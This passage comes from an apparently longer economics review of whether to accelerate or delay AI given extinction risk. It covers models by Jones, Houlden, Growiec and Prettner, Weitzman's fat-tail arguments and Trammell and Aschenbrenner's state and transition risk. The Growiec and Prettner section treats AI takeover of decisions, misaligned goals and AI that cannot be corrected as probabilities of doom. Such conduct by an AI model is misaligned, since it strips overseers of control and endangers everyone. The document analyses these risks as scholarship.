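| 1.01 | 35.0% | 93.4% | 57.2% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

For gammas of 2 and 3, the extinction risk that the gains can justify is nearly the same whether growth is 10 percent or infinite. This is useful because nobody knows how fast AI would make the economy grow. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) argues that the tasks AI can't yet do will delay the large gains and may bring the dangers sooner.

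### Longer lives

The last two columns of the table show the case where AI also halves the death rate, from 1 to 0.5 percent a year, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. With gamma = 2 and 10 percent growth, this raises the acceptable risk from 4.9 to 29 percent. The increase is large because the upper limit on utility, which soon restricts the gains from extra consumption, doesn't restrict the gains from extra years of life. Jones describes longer lives and extinction risk as being "in the same units".

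Nearly all of the 29 percent comes from the medical gains. If AI halved the death rate and did nothing for growth, the acceptable risk under the same formula would still be 26 percent. Unless gamma is close to 1, the economic case for taking a large risk therefore becomes Bostrom's argument about life expectancy.

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) cites a survey in which AI researchers' median estimate of the existential risk was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. With gamma = 2, the planner would refuse either risk for the sake of growth alone, but would accept either one if AI also halved the death rate. Under maxmin expected utility, the planner would refuse even with the lower death rate if the range of plausible risks went above 29 percent.

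When Jones lowers the discount rate far enough, the limit for a singularity with gamma = 2 falls from 7.1 to 3.1 percent, because extinction would destroy a future that now counts for more. But if AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises the limit from 30 to 91 percent. It rises because the planner adds up everyone's welfare, and every later generation would benefit from longer lives. The birth rate also stays the same, so fewer deaths make the population grow faster forever. In a simpler example with a fixed number of births each year and no discounting, doubling everyone's lifespan justifies a risk of up to 50 percent.

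*Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model* (harsimony, 2024), a pseudonymous blog post, also lets AI raise the birth rate. The acceptable extinction risk then depends heavily on how the planner values population. If population growth doubles from 1 to 2 percent a year, the acceptable risk is 52 percent when every additional person counts equally, 36 percent when welfare rises with the logarithm of population, and 8 percent under a more cautious function. People who value additional people differently could therefore agree on every forecast about AI and still reach opposite conclusions.

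Like Bostrom's 97 percent limit, these limits compare adopting AI now with never adopting it, which makes acceleration look better than it is. Suppose the risk is 20 percent, gamma is 2, and AI would bring 10 percent growth and halve the death rate. The risk is well below the 29 percent limit, so the planner adopts AI. But if the planner could safely wait a year, with ordinary growth and death rates in the meantime, waiting would be better as long as it cut the risk from 20 to 19.7 percent. Without the medical gains, a planner facing a 4 percent risk should wait a year if that would cut it to 3.88 percent. Jones acknowledges this problem, writing that it may be best to delay until the risk can't be lowered any further, and that calculations like his apply from then on.

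As in Bostrom's models, a 10 percent chance of extinction counts as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of the population. Jones notes that many people consider the extinction risk worse, which could justify stricter limits.

### Pausing while the economy grows

A commentary on the paper, *'The AI Dilemma'* (Houlden, 2024), puts the first model into calendar time. The risk now accumulates while the AI runs, and the economy grows by 2 percent a year when the AI is off. Running the AI becomes less attractive because stopping it no longer ends growth. With near-log utility, 10 percent growth and a 1 percent yearly risk, the best length of time to run the AI falls from 37 years to 15. With a gamma of 2 or 3, the planner no longer uses the AI at all.

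Houlden then lets the planner pause before starting an AI that would bring 30 percent growth. He estimates that a six-month pause could raise the value of the future by as much as 3.27 percent or lower it by around 0.4 percent if it cut the yearly risk from 1 percent to 0.95 or 0.9 percent. The result depends mainly on curvature and the discount rate.

He also looked for the best length of pause if each year of waiting cuts the yearly risk by about 10 or 20 percent. In his original results, a pause was worthwhile only if utility was weakly curved or the discount rate was low. In one case the best pause was 5 years, which lowered the yearly risk from 1 to 0.6 percent, and in another it was 13 years, which lowered the risk to 0.27 percent.

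In August 2025 Houlden added a correction. His code had returned local optima, which are pauses that were better than slightly longer or shorter ones but not the best overall. With the corrected code, pausing is worthwhile in some additional cases. His original table is therefore poor evidence that strong curvature rules out a pause. For example, with gamma = 2, a 2 percent discount rate and a risk that falls at a rate of 10 percent a year, the best pause in a model of this kind is about 15 years.

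In Houlden's model, delay does harm by postponing rapid growth, and the harm is greater if the planner is impatient. The harm is small when utility is strongly curved, since people who are already fairly rich and getting richer can wait for more. Stopping is safe, as in Jones's model. Houlden remarks that the discount rate could also stand for extinction risks from other sources, but in his model those risks are the same whether the AI is on or off, so using the AI can't reduce them.

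### Spending money on safety

In a 2025 paper, Jones assumes that AI will be developed and asks how much to spend on making it safer. He starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States faced a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent and gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP in response. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per person.

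In the baseline case, AI has a 1 percent chance of killing everyone ten years from now. Spending can eliminate at most half of this risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would eliminate a quarter of it. Jones counts only the interests of people now alive. The best policy in the model is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for the ten years, which lowers the risk from 1 to 0.67 percent. If Jones also counts the interests of one future generation the size of today's population, the best level of spending rises to 29.5 percent of GDP.

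Spending nothing can also be right. In the model, the first dollar is worth spending if

(share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate) × (years available) × (value of removing that risk, in years of GDP) > 1.

In the baseline case this is roughly 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. If the risk were 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent, the product would be 0.3, and the planner should spend nothing. Jones ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions, including risks from 0 to 2 percent. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP but was zero in a third of the simulations.

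The planner in this model can't stop or delay AI, so the question of whether stopping is safe doesn't arise. The results still give some idea of what time is worth to safety work:

| Years until the danger | Best yearly spending | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16.9% of GDP | 0.78% |
| 10 | 15.8% of GDP | 0.67% |
| 20 | 10.2% of GDP | 0.62% |

With more time, the planner spends less each year and still ends up safer. This comparison understates the downside of taking more time, because Jones does not count the loss from receiving AI's benefits later.

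### Doom and abundance

*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) considers several ways in which AI could kill everyone. The economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner ask whether AI that outperforms humans at every economically valuable task will arrive, whether it will take over the important decisions, whether its goals will be misaligned with human welfare, and whether an AI that starts out aligned will be impossible to correct if its goals later turn out to be wrong. If the four probabilities are p1 to p4, the chance of doom is

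p1 × p2 × p3 + p1 × p2 × (1 − p3) × p4.

If each is 50 percent, this comes to 19 percent.

These models assume that explosive growth requires an AI takeover, because human decision-makers would otherwise slow everything down. The largest gains therefore come only with the danger. Someone who thinks people could keep control and still have very fast growth would reject the trade-off from the start.

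Their planner compares a takeover with a world in which the economy grows by 1.75 percent a year and AI poses no extinction risk. In their preferred case, gamma is 1.5, the discount rate is 3 percent, and AI raises growth to 30 percent. The planner should then accept AI only under these conditions:

- If AI is certain to kill everyone eventually, extinction must be at least 196 years away.
- If the danger is immediate, its probability must be below 0.28 percent.
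- If the danger comes from an aligned AI that nobody can correct and that would kill everyone after 50 years, the probability that it can't be corrected must be below about 1.2 percent.
- If the yearly danger keeps rising with the logarithm of consumption, the planner should never accept AI.

With log utility, the planner would accept an immediate risk of 45 percent, or certain extinction after only 42 years.

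The 0.28 percent limit is far stricter than anything in Jones's table, mostly because Growiec and Prettner value life more highly. Jones chose his utility function so that a year of life is worth six years of consumption. Growiec and Prettner instead set utility to zero at the minimum consumption needed for survival, and their results fit a starting consumption of about 47,000 times that minimum. With gamma = 1.5, a year of life is then worth about 430 years of consumption, far above values based on people's behavior or government guidelines. Valuing a year of life at six years of consumption, with everything else unchanged, would raise the limit to about 16 percent. Their finding that a cautious planner should reject almost any risk is therefore much less secure than it looks.

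They also calculate that, with log utility, the planner would give up as much as 87.5 percent of consumption every year, forever, to avoid a 10 percent chance of immediate extinction. That figure assumes the whole risk is removed for certain, which no safety program can guarantee, so it is a weaker guide to a sensible budget than Jones's estimates are.

*The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) offers one reason why actual spending is so low. People who expect humanity to die out have less reason to invest in the future, including in humanity's survival. Parents can partly make up for their own mortality by having children, but extinction would kill the children too. If this is right, stronger warnings about extinction could make people more impatient and less willing to accept a delay.

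*The Economics of p(doom)* treats delay as giving up AI for good, which forgoes the entire gain from faster growth. The paper accounts for pandemics, nuclear war and other dangers by raising the discount rate, and this adjustment changes little as long as AI doesn't affect those dangers. If AI reduced them, gambling on AI would look better at any gamma. The paper argues that this effect would probably be small, because humanity could expect to last for thousands of years or more without AI but only for decades with an AI that might be misaligned. That comparison assumes that such an AI would probably kill everyone. If the risk from AI were only a few percent, even a modest reduction in the other dangers could be worth as much as avoiding that risk.

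## Whether fat-tailed gains offset fat-tailed losses

Jones gives his planner a known growth rate, such as 10 percent a year, but nobody knows how rich AI could make people or how poor a disaster could leave the survivors. A distribution has a fat tail if outcomes lose probability slowly as they get more extreme, and the extremes might then matter more than the likely outcomes. Wealth has a fat tail because a few people own about a million times the average, while height has thin tails because nobody is twice as tall as the average person.

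If the possible losses from AI have a fat tail, a cautious planner might refuse to take any risk. The possible gains may have a fat tail too, but the two tails don't cancel out under the utility functions economists normally use. The curvature of the utility function determines which tail can dominate, and the other then has little effect.

### The dismal theorem

The worry about fat-tailed losses comes from the economics of climate change. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) asked how much consumption people should give up today to have one more unit for certain in about two centuries. The answer depends on expected marginal utility, which is the average value of that extra unit across possible futures. The unit is worth most in futures where people are very poor.

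Suppose the logarithm of future consumption follows a bell curve. If people know how wide the curve is, terrible outcomes become less likely so fast as they get worse that expected marginal utility, the average value of an extra unit of consumption, is finite. But people have to estimate the width from a limited number of observations, and the true curve could always be wider than they think. Averaging over the possible widths gives a distribution with fatter tails, in which the probability of a disaster falls only as a power of its size on the logarithmic scale. The value of an extra unit rises exponentially with that size, and an exponential eventually outgrows any power, so expected marginal utility is infinite however many observations people have.

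Weitzman called this the dismal theorem. Taken literally, it means that people should give up almost everything to make the future slightly safer. Weitzman rejected that reading and set a minimum level of consumption that depends on the value of a life. Expected marginal utility is then finite, but it grows without limit as that value rises. For example, if gamma is 2 and survival is worth 1,000 times current consumption, the formula implies that people should give up 83 percent of their consumption to avoid a 0.5 percent chance of a catastrophe that ends all life. If survival is worth only 100 times current consumption, they should give up 33 percent.

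Weitzman thought the theorem might also apply to about half a dozen other threats, including pandemics and "runaway computer systems", though he considered climate change more worrying.

### Why only one tail can dominate

Let X be a multiple of today's consumption, with

P(X > x) = x^(−a) for x of at least 1.

The smaller a is, the fatter the tail. X has a 1 percent chance of exceeding 100 if a = 1, and a 10 percent chance if a = 0.5.

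Suppose AI multiplies consumption by X. Leaving out the constant, expected utility is the integral from 1 to infinity of

a × x^(−a−1) × x^(1−gamma) / (1 − gamma).

The powers of x add up to −a − gamma. The integral is infinite if this total is −1 or higher, so for gamma below 1, expected utility is infinite when a is at most 1 − gamma.

Suppose AI divides consumption by X instead. Utility then contains x^(gamma−1), and multiplying by the probability density gives x^(gamma − a − 2). For gamma above 1, expected utility is minus infinity when a is at most gamma − 1. Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, reached an equivalent condition in a simplified version of Weitzman's argument.

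With gamma = 0.5, utility is twice the square root of consumption, so a hundredfold rise in consumption multiplies utility by ten. If a = 0.5, a gain a hundred times as large is one tenth as likely. Each further hundredfold step therefore adds the same amount to average utility, which makes the average infinite. Losses can't offset this, because falling from today's consumption to zero lowers utility by only 2 units.

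With gamma = 2, utility is a constant minus 1/c, and the positions of gains and losses are reversed. Even infinite consumption would add only 1 unit of utility to today's level, while the expected loss is infinite if a is 1 or less. If a is 1.5, the expected loss is 2 units, so someone offered a gamble between that loss and infinite consumption should accept only if infinite consumption is more than twice as likely. If a is 1.1, the expected loss is 10 units, and infinite consumption would have to be more than ten times as likely.

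No single value of gamma lets both tails diverge. When gamma is below 1, utility is bounded below but not above, and when gamma is above 1, the reverse is true. *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* (Pindyck 2010) gives 1.5 to 4 as the range for gamma in macroeconomics and finance. In that range, a fat tail of explosive growth adds very little to expected utility.

Weitzman's distribution also has a fat tail of gains. For someone with a gamma of 0.5 who accepted it, the future would have infinite expected utility, even though one more guaranteed unit of consumption would also be infinitely valuable. Weitzman (2009), in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, avoids this by assuming that welfare has an upper limit, so only losses are unbounded.

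### When both tails are infinite

Log utility has no upper or lower bound, but it rises and falls so slowly that its expected value stays finite under the tails above. The expected gain and the expected loss are both 1/a, which is finite for any positive a.

Expected gains and losses diverge only if the logarithm of consumption itself has a fat tail. Suppose gains and losses are equally likely, and the chance that the logarithm changes by more than y is 1/y, for y of at least 1. Consumption then has a 1 percent chance of changing by a factor of more than 10^43. The expected gain and the expected loss in the logarithm are both infinite, so the expected change is undefined.

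Cutting off the extremes doesn't fix this. If an economist ignores changes in the logarithm of consumption larger than some limit L in either direction, the gains and losses cancel out exactly. If the economist cuts off gains at L and losses at 2L, the gamble looks as bad as a certain loss of 29 percent of consumption, however large L is. If the economist cuts off gains at L and losses at L squared, the gamble looks worse as L rises. People could therefore reach any conclusion they liked about the same gamble by choosing different cutoffs.

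### Why extinction has a finite cost

In the standard utility function with gamma above 1, utility falls without limit as consumption approaches zero, but being dead is not the same as being extremely poor. With Jones's figures and gamma = 2, life today has a utility of 6 and death has a utility of 0. Utility falls to 0 at a seventh of today's consumption and to −93 at a hundredth, so survivors that poor would be far worse off than if they had died.

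Some disasters might be worse than death, such as the long future of suffering that Pettigrew considers. But if the danger is that AI kills everyone, the loss is 6, no matter how fat the tail of extreme poverty is. Whether to take the gamble then depends on the probabilities again. The table shows the largest one-time extinction risk that a planner should accept if AI otherwise multiplies consumption by X and the alternative is to keep today's consumption forever. Life today is worth 6 in every column.

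| a | Chance of a hundredfold gain | Gamma = 0.5 | Log utility | Gamma = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.01% | 10% | 8% | 5% |
| 1 | 1% | 25% | 14% | 8% |
| 0.6 | 6% | 63% | 22% | 9% |
| 0.5 | 10% | anything short of certainty | 25% | 10% |

Jones found that with gamma = 2, even infinite consumption would raise the limit only to 14 percent. With gamma = 0.5, a small change in beliefs about the far tail has an enormous effect, and nobody has the evidence to distinguish a = 0.5 from a = 0.6.

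### Replies to Weitzman

William Nordhaus, a pioneer of climate economics, was an early critic of the dismal theorem. In *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009), he granted that the choice of distribution matters but thought the theorem's conditions were too limited to cover many uncertain situations. In his 2010 draft, he imagines that humanity could deflect an asteroid for $10 trillion. If consumption near zero is infinitely bad, humanity should pay even if the chance of a collision is 1 in 10^1,000,000. Since no society would do that, Nordhaus suggests treating near-zero consumption as extremely bad but not infinitely bad.

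Pindyck makes a similar proposal. In his example, warming of T degrees divides consumption by 1 + T, and gamma is 2. He compares a fat-tailed distribution for T with a thin-tailed one, each with about a 10 percent chance of at least 4.5°C. Expected marginal utility is infinite under the fat-tailed distribution and 13 under the thin-tailed one. But if marginal utility stops rising before warming reaches just under 10°C, the point at which consumption has fallen by about 90 percent, expected marginal utility is higher under the thin-tailed distribution. That distribution gives more probability to warming of 2 or 3 degrees, and the extreme outcomes in the fat-tailed one no longer add enough to offset this.

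Infinite gains stay infinite under a limit on marginal utility, because an extra unit of wealth is already worth little to the very rich. Making them finite requires a limit on total utility. The reasons for the two limits are similar, though. Anyone who finds it absurd to pay $10 trillion to avoid a tiny risk should also find it absurd to accept near-certain extinction for a tiny chance at infinite wealth.

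Nordhaus also estimated the tail from data on output per person in 188 countries from 1950 to 2007. Output fell by more than half in 1.1 percent of country-years, mostly because of wars and turmoil in commodity prices. He estimated an exponent of about 4.2 for all large declines and about 2.4 for declines of more than 70 percent. If these exponents are a, expected utility would be minus infinity only with a gamma of at least 5.2 or 3.4, respectively. The second figure is within Pindyck's range, so the evidence is less reassuring than Nordhaus suggests. It is also weak evidence about AI, because every country in the data survived. And the data cover only declines, so they don't show how fat the tail of growth is.

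Horowitz and Lange (2014), in *Cost–benefit analysis under uncertainty*, raise a different objection. They show that people should spend only a finite amount on protection even if the first unit is infinitely valuable. Suppose gamma is 2, and there is a 1 percent chance that future consumption will be zero and a 99 percent chance that people will be too rich to need help. People should then save about 9 percent of today's consumption. Once they have some savings, their consumption can no longer fall to zero, so the next unit saved is worth much less.

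This works only if the savings survive the catastrophe. Millner (2013), in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, doubts that such a safe store exists for climate change, and it certainly doesn't exist for human extinction. The objection also doesn't affect the argument from infinite growth, because in that argument total utility becomes infinite while the value of one more unit stays finite.

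Nordhaus also objects that the dismal theorem leaves out policy, and this objection is more useful for comparing delay with acceleration. If nothing could prevent the very worst asteroid strikes, he notes, those strikes shouldn't affect what people do about asteroids. Millner responds by letting policy change the tail. For AI, suppose gamma is 2 and, on the loss side, a is 0.9 under acceleration and 1.2 under delay. Acceleration then has an expected utility of minus infinity and delay has a finite one, so delay is better whatever the gains. But if a is 1 or less under both policies, both have an expected utility of minus infinity, and the theorem gives no way to rank them.

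Millner concludes that only the objections to the utility function are sound. He shows that a more general function gives finite results with fat tails, but warns that limits on each person's utility don't guarantee a limit for society. A tiny minority of extremely cautious people could make a catastrophe infinitely bad for society. By the same logic, a tiny minority with an extreme appetite for wealth could make growth infinitely good.

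Weitzman replied to his critics that infinity had distracted them from the real problem. In *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2011), he accepts that economists can make the result finite in many ways, but points out that it then depends on obscure details of the method they choose. He roughly calculates that avoiding a 5 percent chance of something like the death of humanity is worth ten years of income per person, and says this figure has serious flaws.

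Weitzman also argued that people who trust a fat-tailed and a thin-tailed model equally should lean toward the fat-tailed one, just as a homeowner with conflicting advice should probably insure against fire. This seems right when the insurance is harmless. But he added that proposed solutions have bad tails too. For example, carbon dioxide buried underground might escape. Delaying AI could also go badly if a careless rival takes the lead, so his argument favors delay only if acceleration has the fatter tail of losses.

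### Tiny chances of enormous gains

Fanaticism, the willingness to give up any ordinary good for a tiny chance of a large enough gain, is the opposite of the problem in Nordhaus's asteroid example. With gamma = 0.5 and life today worth 6, a planner should accept a 99 percent risk of extinction if the remaining 1 percent would make everyone about 89,000 times richer. With log utility, consumption would have to grow by a factor of 10^258, which seems implausibly large. With gamma = 2, no gain is large enough to justify that risk.

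A ceiling on utility therefore prevents fanaticism about wealth. Its drawback is that people near the ceiling become almost indifferent to further improvement. In the example with gamma = 2, life at ten times today's consumption is worth 6.9 out of a possible 7, so people that rich should refuse even a 2 percent extinction risk in exchange for infinite wealth, a refusal many people would find sensible.

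A ceiling on the number of lives that matter is harder to accept. On the total utilitarian version of the impersonal view, a thousand times as many equally happy people are a thousand times as good, even if each person's utility has a limit. If the number of future people has a tail with a ≤ 1, the expected value of a happy future is infinite. But a miserable future could contain just as many people, so both tails can diverge, which again leaves the sum undefined.

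A planner who accepts infinite gains has reason to accelerate AI because of them only if delay would rule out explosive growth altogether. If explosive growth would still be possible after a delay, even if less likely, both options have infinite expected utility, and the planner needs some other way to compare them.

Explosive growth is plausible enough that considering it isn't fanatical. The charge of fanaticism applies to arguments that rely mostly on the far end of the tail, where consumption is thousands or millions of times higher than today.

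### How far growth could go

Jones's argument about the tasks AI can't do gives some idea of how fat the tail of gains might be. In its strictest form, the argument assumes that every product needs some work that AI can't speed up. If that work makes up a fraction r of the total, and AI does everything else instantly, output can rise by a factor of at most 1/r. Automating 90 percent of the work would then make output at most ten times as large, and automating 99 percent at most a hundred times.

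Someone who thinks r is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1 gives a 1 percent chance to a gain of at least a hundredfold and a 0.1 percent chance to one of at least a thousandfold. This tail has a = 1, which is too thin to make expected utility infinite when gamma = 0.5. For a to be 0.5, they would have to give a 10 percent chance to r being below 1 percent and a 1 percent chance to r being below 0.01 percent. An economy that can replace scarce human work with something else would grow more than this. If there is any chance that AI will do everything, r could be zero, and only other limits would keep the gains finite.

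Human decision-making might limit growth, if Growiec and Prettner are right that explosive growth requires an AI takeover. Energy is another limit. Humanity uses roughly 20 terawatts of power, and Earth absorbs roughly 120,000 terawatts of sunlight, about 6,000 times as much. If output grew by 30 percent a year and needed as much energy per unit as it does now, energy use would equal the sunlight Earth absorbs in about 33 years. Greater efficiency or expansion into space could raise this limit but not remove it. Measured growth has so far been nowhere near explosive, so the evidence for any particular limit is indirect.

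Physical limits make the gains finite, but Weitzman's complaint about obscure details still applies. With gamma = 0.5 and a = 0.5, the planner in the table accepts any extinction risk short of certainty if consumption can rise without limit. The acceptable risk is 59 percent if consumption can rise at most 6,000-fold, and 82 percent if it can rise at most a trillionfold. With gamma = 2, the acceptable risk is 10 percent under either limit.

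### What maxmin does with growth

Plain maxmin ignores the upper tail because it compares only worst outcomes. Under maxmin expected utility, a planner considers gains, but only under the most pessimistic distribution in the planner's set. Suppose gamma is 0.5 and the planner thinks a is between 0.6 and 2. Expected utility is lowest at a = 2, where the tail of gains is thinnest, so the largest acceptable extinction risk is 10 percent rather than 63 percent. Infinite gains make a difference only if every distribution in the set has them.

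Forgone growth matters much more if the planner counts it as a loss, as under minimax regret. Suppose a planner must either launch AI now or never launch it. If AI turns out to be deadly, launching it loses 6 units of utility. If it turns out to be safe and multiplies consumption by M, never launching it forgoes the utility gained from that increase. For gamma = 0.5, the regret from never launching exceeds 6 once M is greater than 16. For log utility, M has to exceed about 400. For gamma = 2, this regret can never exceed 1, so the planner refuses to launch.

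A temporary delay gives up much less. If people have 40 years left to live and the delay lasts one year, they lose 40 years of life from extinction but only one year of greater wealth from waiting. The regret from waiting is then larger only if M exceeds about 14,600 with gamma = 0.5, or 10^104 with log utility.

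## Models in which standing still is itself dangerous

Jones's planner can switch off the AI and face no further risk. But a world that stopped developing technology today would still have nuclear weapons and laboratories able to engineer viruses. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, therefore assume that some dangerous technology already exists. They conclude that the rate of progress that minimizes total risk is "typically positive and may easily be high".

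Leopold Aschenbrenner, now better known for his AI forecasts, began this work at Columbia University. In his first draft, from 2019, he found that faster growth raises the risk of catastrophe at first but improves humanity's chances in the long run. He wrote that catastrophe may be unavoidable if the danger grows quickly with the size of the economy and the returns to research diminish quickly. In the next draft, Aschenbrenner (2020) warned that even a short period of stagnation could do lasting damage. The economist Philip Trammell, who had mentored him, later became his coauthor, and they replaced the original model with a simpler one.

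### Less time at each dangerous level

A world with large nuclear arsenals faces a state risk, because it is in some danger every year even if nobody invents anything new. In the simplest model in the December 2024 version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) let the hazard rate depend only on the level of technology, A. The total hazard is then

H = ∫ (hazard rate at level A) / (speed of progress at level A) dA.

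Suppose the world spends 50 years at a level with a yearly hazard of 0.1 percent, and then 50 years at one with a yearly hazard of 0.3 percent, before it reaches safety. The total hazard is 0.05 + 0.15 = 0.20, which means an 18 percent chance of catastrophe. If progress is twice as fast, each level lasts 25 years, the total hazard is 0.10, and the chance of catastrophe is just under 10 percent. The more dangerous level arrives 25 years sooner, so speed may look reckless to people at the time even though it lowers the total risk.

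If progress stops for good, the hazard rate never falls, and a catastrophe is certain to happen eventually. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that sends the world back to 1924. The yearly risk might be lower than today's, but humanity would have to go through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again. An eventual catastrophe could still be far off, since a world with a constant yearly hazard of 0.1 percent has a 65 percent chance of lasting another 430 years.

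Speed lowers the chance that a catastrophe ever happens only if technology eventually makes the world safe enough. If it doesn't, the total hazard is infinite and catastrophe is certain, usually at any speed. Trammell and Aschenbrenner infer that in this model, acceleration either helps or makes no difference. But acceleration can still change when the catastrophe happens. A civilization that stays at a yearly hazard of 0.1 percent lasts 1,000 years on average, while one that advances quickly to a permanent yearly hazard of 1 percent lasts about 100.

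### Why a richer world might be safer

A fuller model gives a reason to expect the danger to fall. Each year, a planner chooses what fraction x of the possible consumption people get to enjoy. The planner gives up the rest for safety, for example by paying for pandemic detection or by banning a risky product. The hazard rate is

constant × A^α × x^β.

In the simulation, α is 1 and β is 2. If technology doubles and the planner does nothing for safety, the hazard rate doubles. If the planner instead keeps consumption at its old level, x falls to one half and the hazard rate falls to 2 × (1/2)² = 1/2 of its old level.

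As in Jones's model, the planner is more willing to pay for safety in a rich society. The hazard rate therefore rises while people are fairly poor and falls once they are rich enough. Economists call this pattern a Kuznets curve and have used it to describe pollution. Faster growth makes the hazard rate start to fall sooner. The prospect of faster growth also makes the planner more careful now, because there is more to lose.

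Humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely in this model only if gamma is greater than 1. When gamma is 1 or less, extra consumption stays so attractive that the planner never reduces the hazard rate fast enough. The high curvature that makes lasting safety possible here also made Jones's planner reluctant to gamble on AI.

The simulation starts in 1949, with a gamma of 1.5 and yearly growth of 2 percent. The hazard rate reaches 0.1 percent in 2024 and peaks around 2049. From 2024 on, humanity has a 65 percent chance of surviving for good. A sudden ten-year jump in technology would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points.

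In the short run, the simulation's numbers imply that the same jump would raise the risk, increasing the chance of a catastrophe in the following 15 years from 1.7 to 2.1 percent. A reader commenting on *Existential risk and economic growth*, a forum post about Aschenbrenner's 2019 draft, noticed the same pattern over the first 100 years. Safety is therefore a reason to slow down for people who care only about the next few decades, but a reason to speed up for those who care about the whole future. In Bostrom's models, by contrast, concern for people now alive favored speed, because they needed the cures.

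The simulation is only an illustration. Trammell and Aschenbrenner took the 0.1 percent hazard rate from a well-known report on climate change and chose some of the other numbers to make the curve easy to see. Their planner spends nothing on safety until about 2049, which they admit is unappealing, though a different hazard function would fix it. After the peak, the hazard rate eventually falls by only about 0.4 percent a year, and more than nine tenths of the remaining hazard comes after 2049. The model therefore covers centuries, far longer than the span of years that most of the dispute about AI concerns.

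### Transition risk and the safest speed

Transition risk is the danger of the advance itself. In slides for a January 2025 conference, Trammell and Aschenbrenner gave two examples: a virology lab working at the frontier and "building an AI with unknown but immediate impact".

Transition risk, the chance that a new technology causes a catastrophe when people first try it, may not depend on speed. If ten technologies each carry a 2 percent risk, the combined risk is 18 percent, whether people take five years or twenty to try them all. Only leaving some untried would reduce it, so if transition risk is the only danger, stopping is safest. But if hurrying raises the risk of each technology to 3 percent, the combined risk rises to 26 percent, and going slowly is safer than going fast.

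In this model, the yearly hazard from transitions is proportional to speed^ζ, where the exponent ζ differs between cases. Faster progress also means fewer years of that hazard, so the total is proportional to speed^(ζ−1). If ζ is 1, as in Jones's model of AI, speed doesn't affect the total. If ζ is greater than 1, faster progress raises it.

Most real situations involve both kinds of risk. Let v be the speed of progress, with v = 1 for the present speed. The world that had to pass through two dangerous levels has a state risk of 0.2/v. Suppose that transitions add 0.05v, which corresponds to ζ = 2. The total hazard is

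H(v) = 0.2/v + 0.05v.

At the present speed this is 0.25. Setting the derivative, −0.2/v² + 0.05, to zero gives v = 2, where H is 0.20. Doubling the speed therefore lowers the chance of catastrophe from 22 to 18 percent, and going any faster raises it again. If the two numbers trade places, so that H(v) = 0.05/v + 0.2v, the safest speed is half the present one:

| Speed | H if time is the main danger (0.2/v + 0.05v) | H if hurry is the main danger (0.05/v + 0.2v) |
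|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.43 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.43 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.81 |

At the present speed, the total hazard is 0.25 in both cases, so the total isn't enough to determine whether to speed up or slow down. That depends on how much of the danger comes from taking time and how much from moving fast. In general, if H(v) = a/v + bv, the safest speed is the square root of a/b, and slowing down a little is safer whenever b is greater than a.

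The safest speed is never zero in this example, because a/v grows without limit as v approaches zero. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter, quotes the same result from the December 2025 version: "as long as there is any state risk at all, it remains positive". The newsletter then claims that slower progress is safer only under extremely narrow conditions. That doesn't follow, because the safest speed can be positive and still far below the present one.

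### When acceleration raises the total risk

Trammell and Aschenbrenner name several conditions under which faster progress makes a catastrophe more likely. One is that safety measures do not speed up with everything else. In their example, the hazard rate is A × (1 + t)^(−2), where the second factor stands for policies and tools that improve at a fixed pace however fast A grows. If A stays at 1, the total hazard is 1 and humanity has a 37 percent chance of surviving. If A grows as the square root of 1 + t, the total hazard is 2 and the chance falls to 14 percent. If A grows as (1 + t)^1.5, the total hazard is infinite and the chance is zero. Standing still is the safest of these paths because safety improves even when A does not grow.

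This case closely resembles a common worry about AI, that capabilities are advancing faster than anyone's ability to control them. The reader who commented on the 2019 draft also mentioned Wei Dai's argument that safe AGI is harder to build than unsafe AGI. If that is right, a general speed-up could bring unsafe AGI forward by more than safe AGI.

A temporary boom can also raise the total risk. If technology rises above its normal path for a few years and then falls back, the world spends those years at a more dangerous level without getting any closer to safety.

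Hurried transitions are another way for acceleration to do harm. Without any safety policy, this happens whenever ζ is greater than 1. Once an ideal planner is spending on safety, a brief acceleration raises the total only if ζ is greater than

1 + β/(γ − 1),

where γ is gamma. With the simulation's values the threshold is 5, and with a gamma of 3 it is 2. The planner responds to faster progress with stricter safety measures, which is why the threshold is higher. But the authors say that their model exaggerates how cheaply one measure can cover several dangers at once. Testing wastewater for new viruses does protect against many experiments at the same time, while each lab needs its own safety equipment.

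Finally, real governments may set worse policy than an ideal planner, who would take the danger seriously even without caring much about the distant future. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that a severe and lasting policy failure could reverse their result, and they cite Shulman and Thornley (2024), who argue that present policy is far from ideal.

### Whether the dangerous period will end

The astronomer Carl Sagan thought civilizations may go through a "time of perils" after they become able to destroy themselves and before they learn to manage that power. The long-run case for speed depends on getting through this period. In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022), and later in *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad questions whether there is good reason to expect the danger to pass. People who think existential risk is high today usually blame new technology, and future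 technology will probably be more powerful.

The chance of survival depends heavily on how long the perils last. At Thorstad's illustrative risk of 20 percent per century, humanity has a 64 percent chance of surviving two centuries of peril and an 11 percent chance of surviving ten. If all the danger were state risk, doubling the speed of progress would shorten ten centuries to five and raise the chance to 33 percent. Pessimists about the present therefore have the most to gain from speed, but only if a safe period follows.

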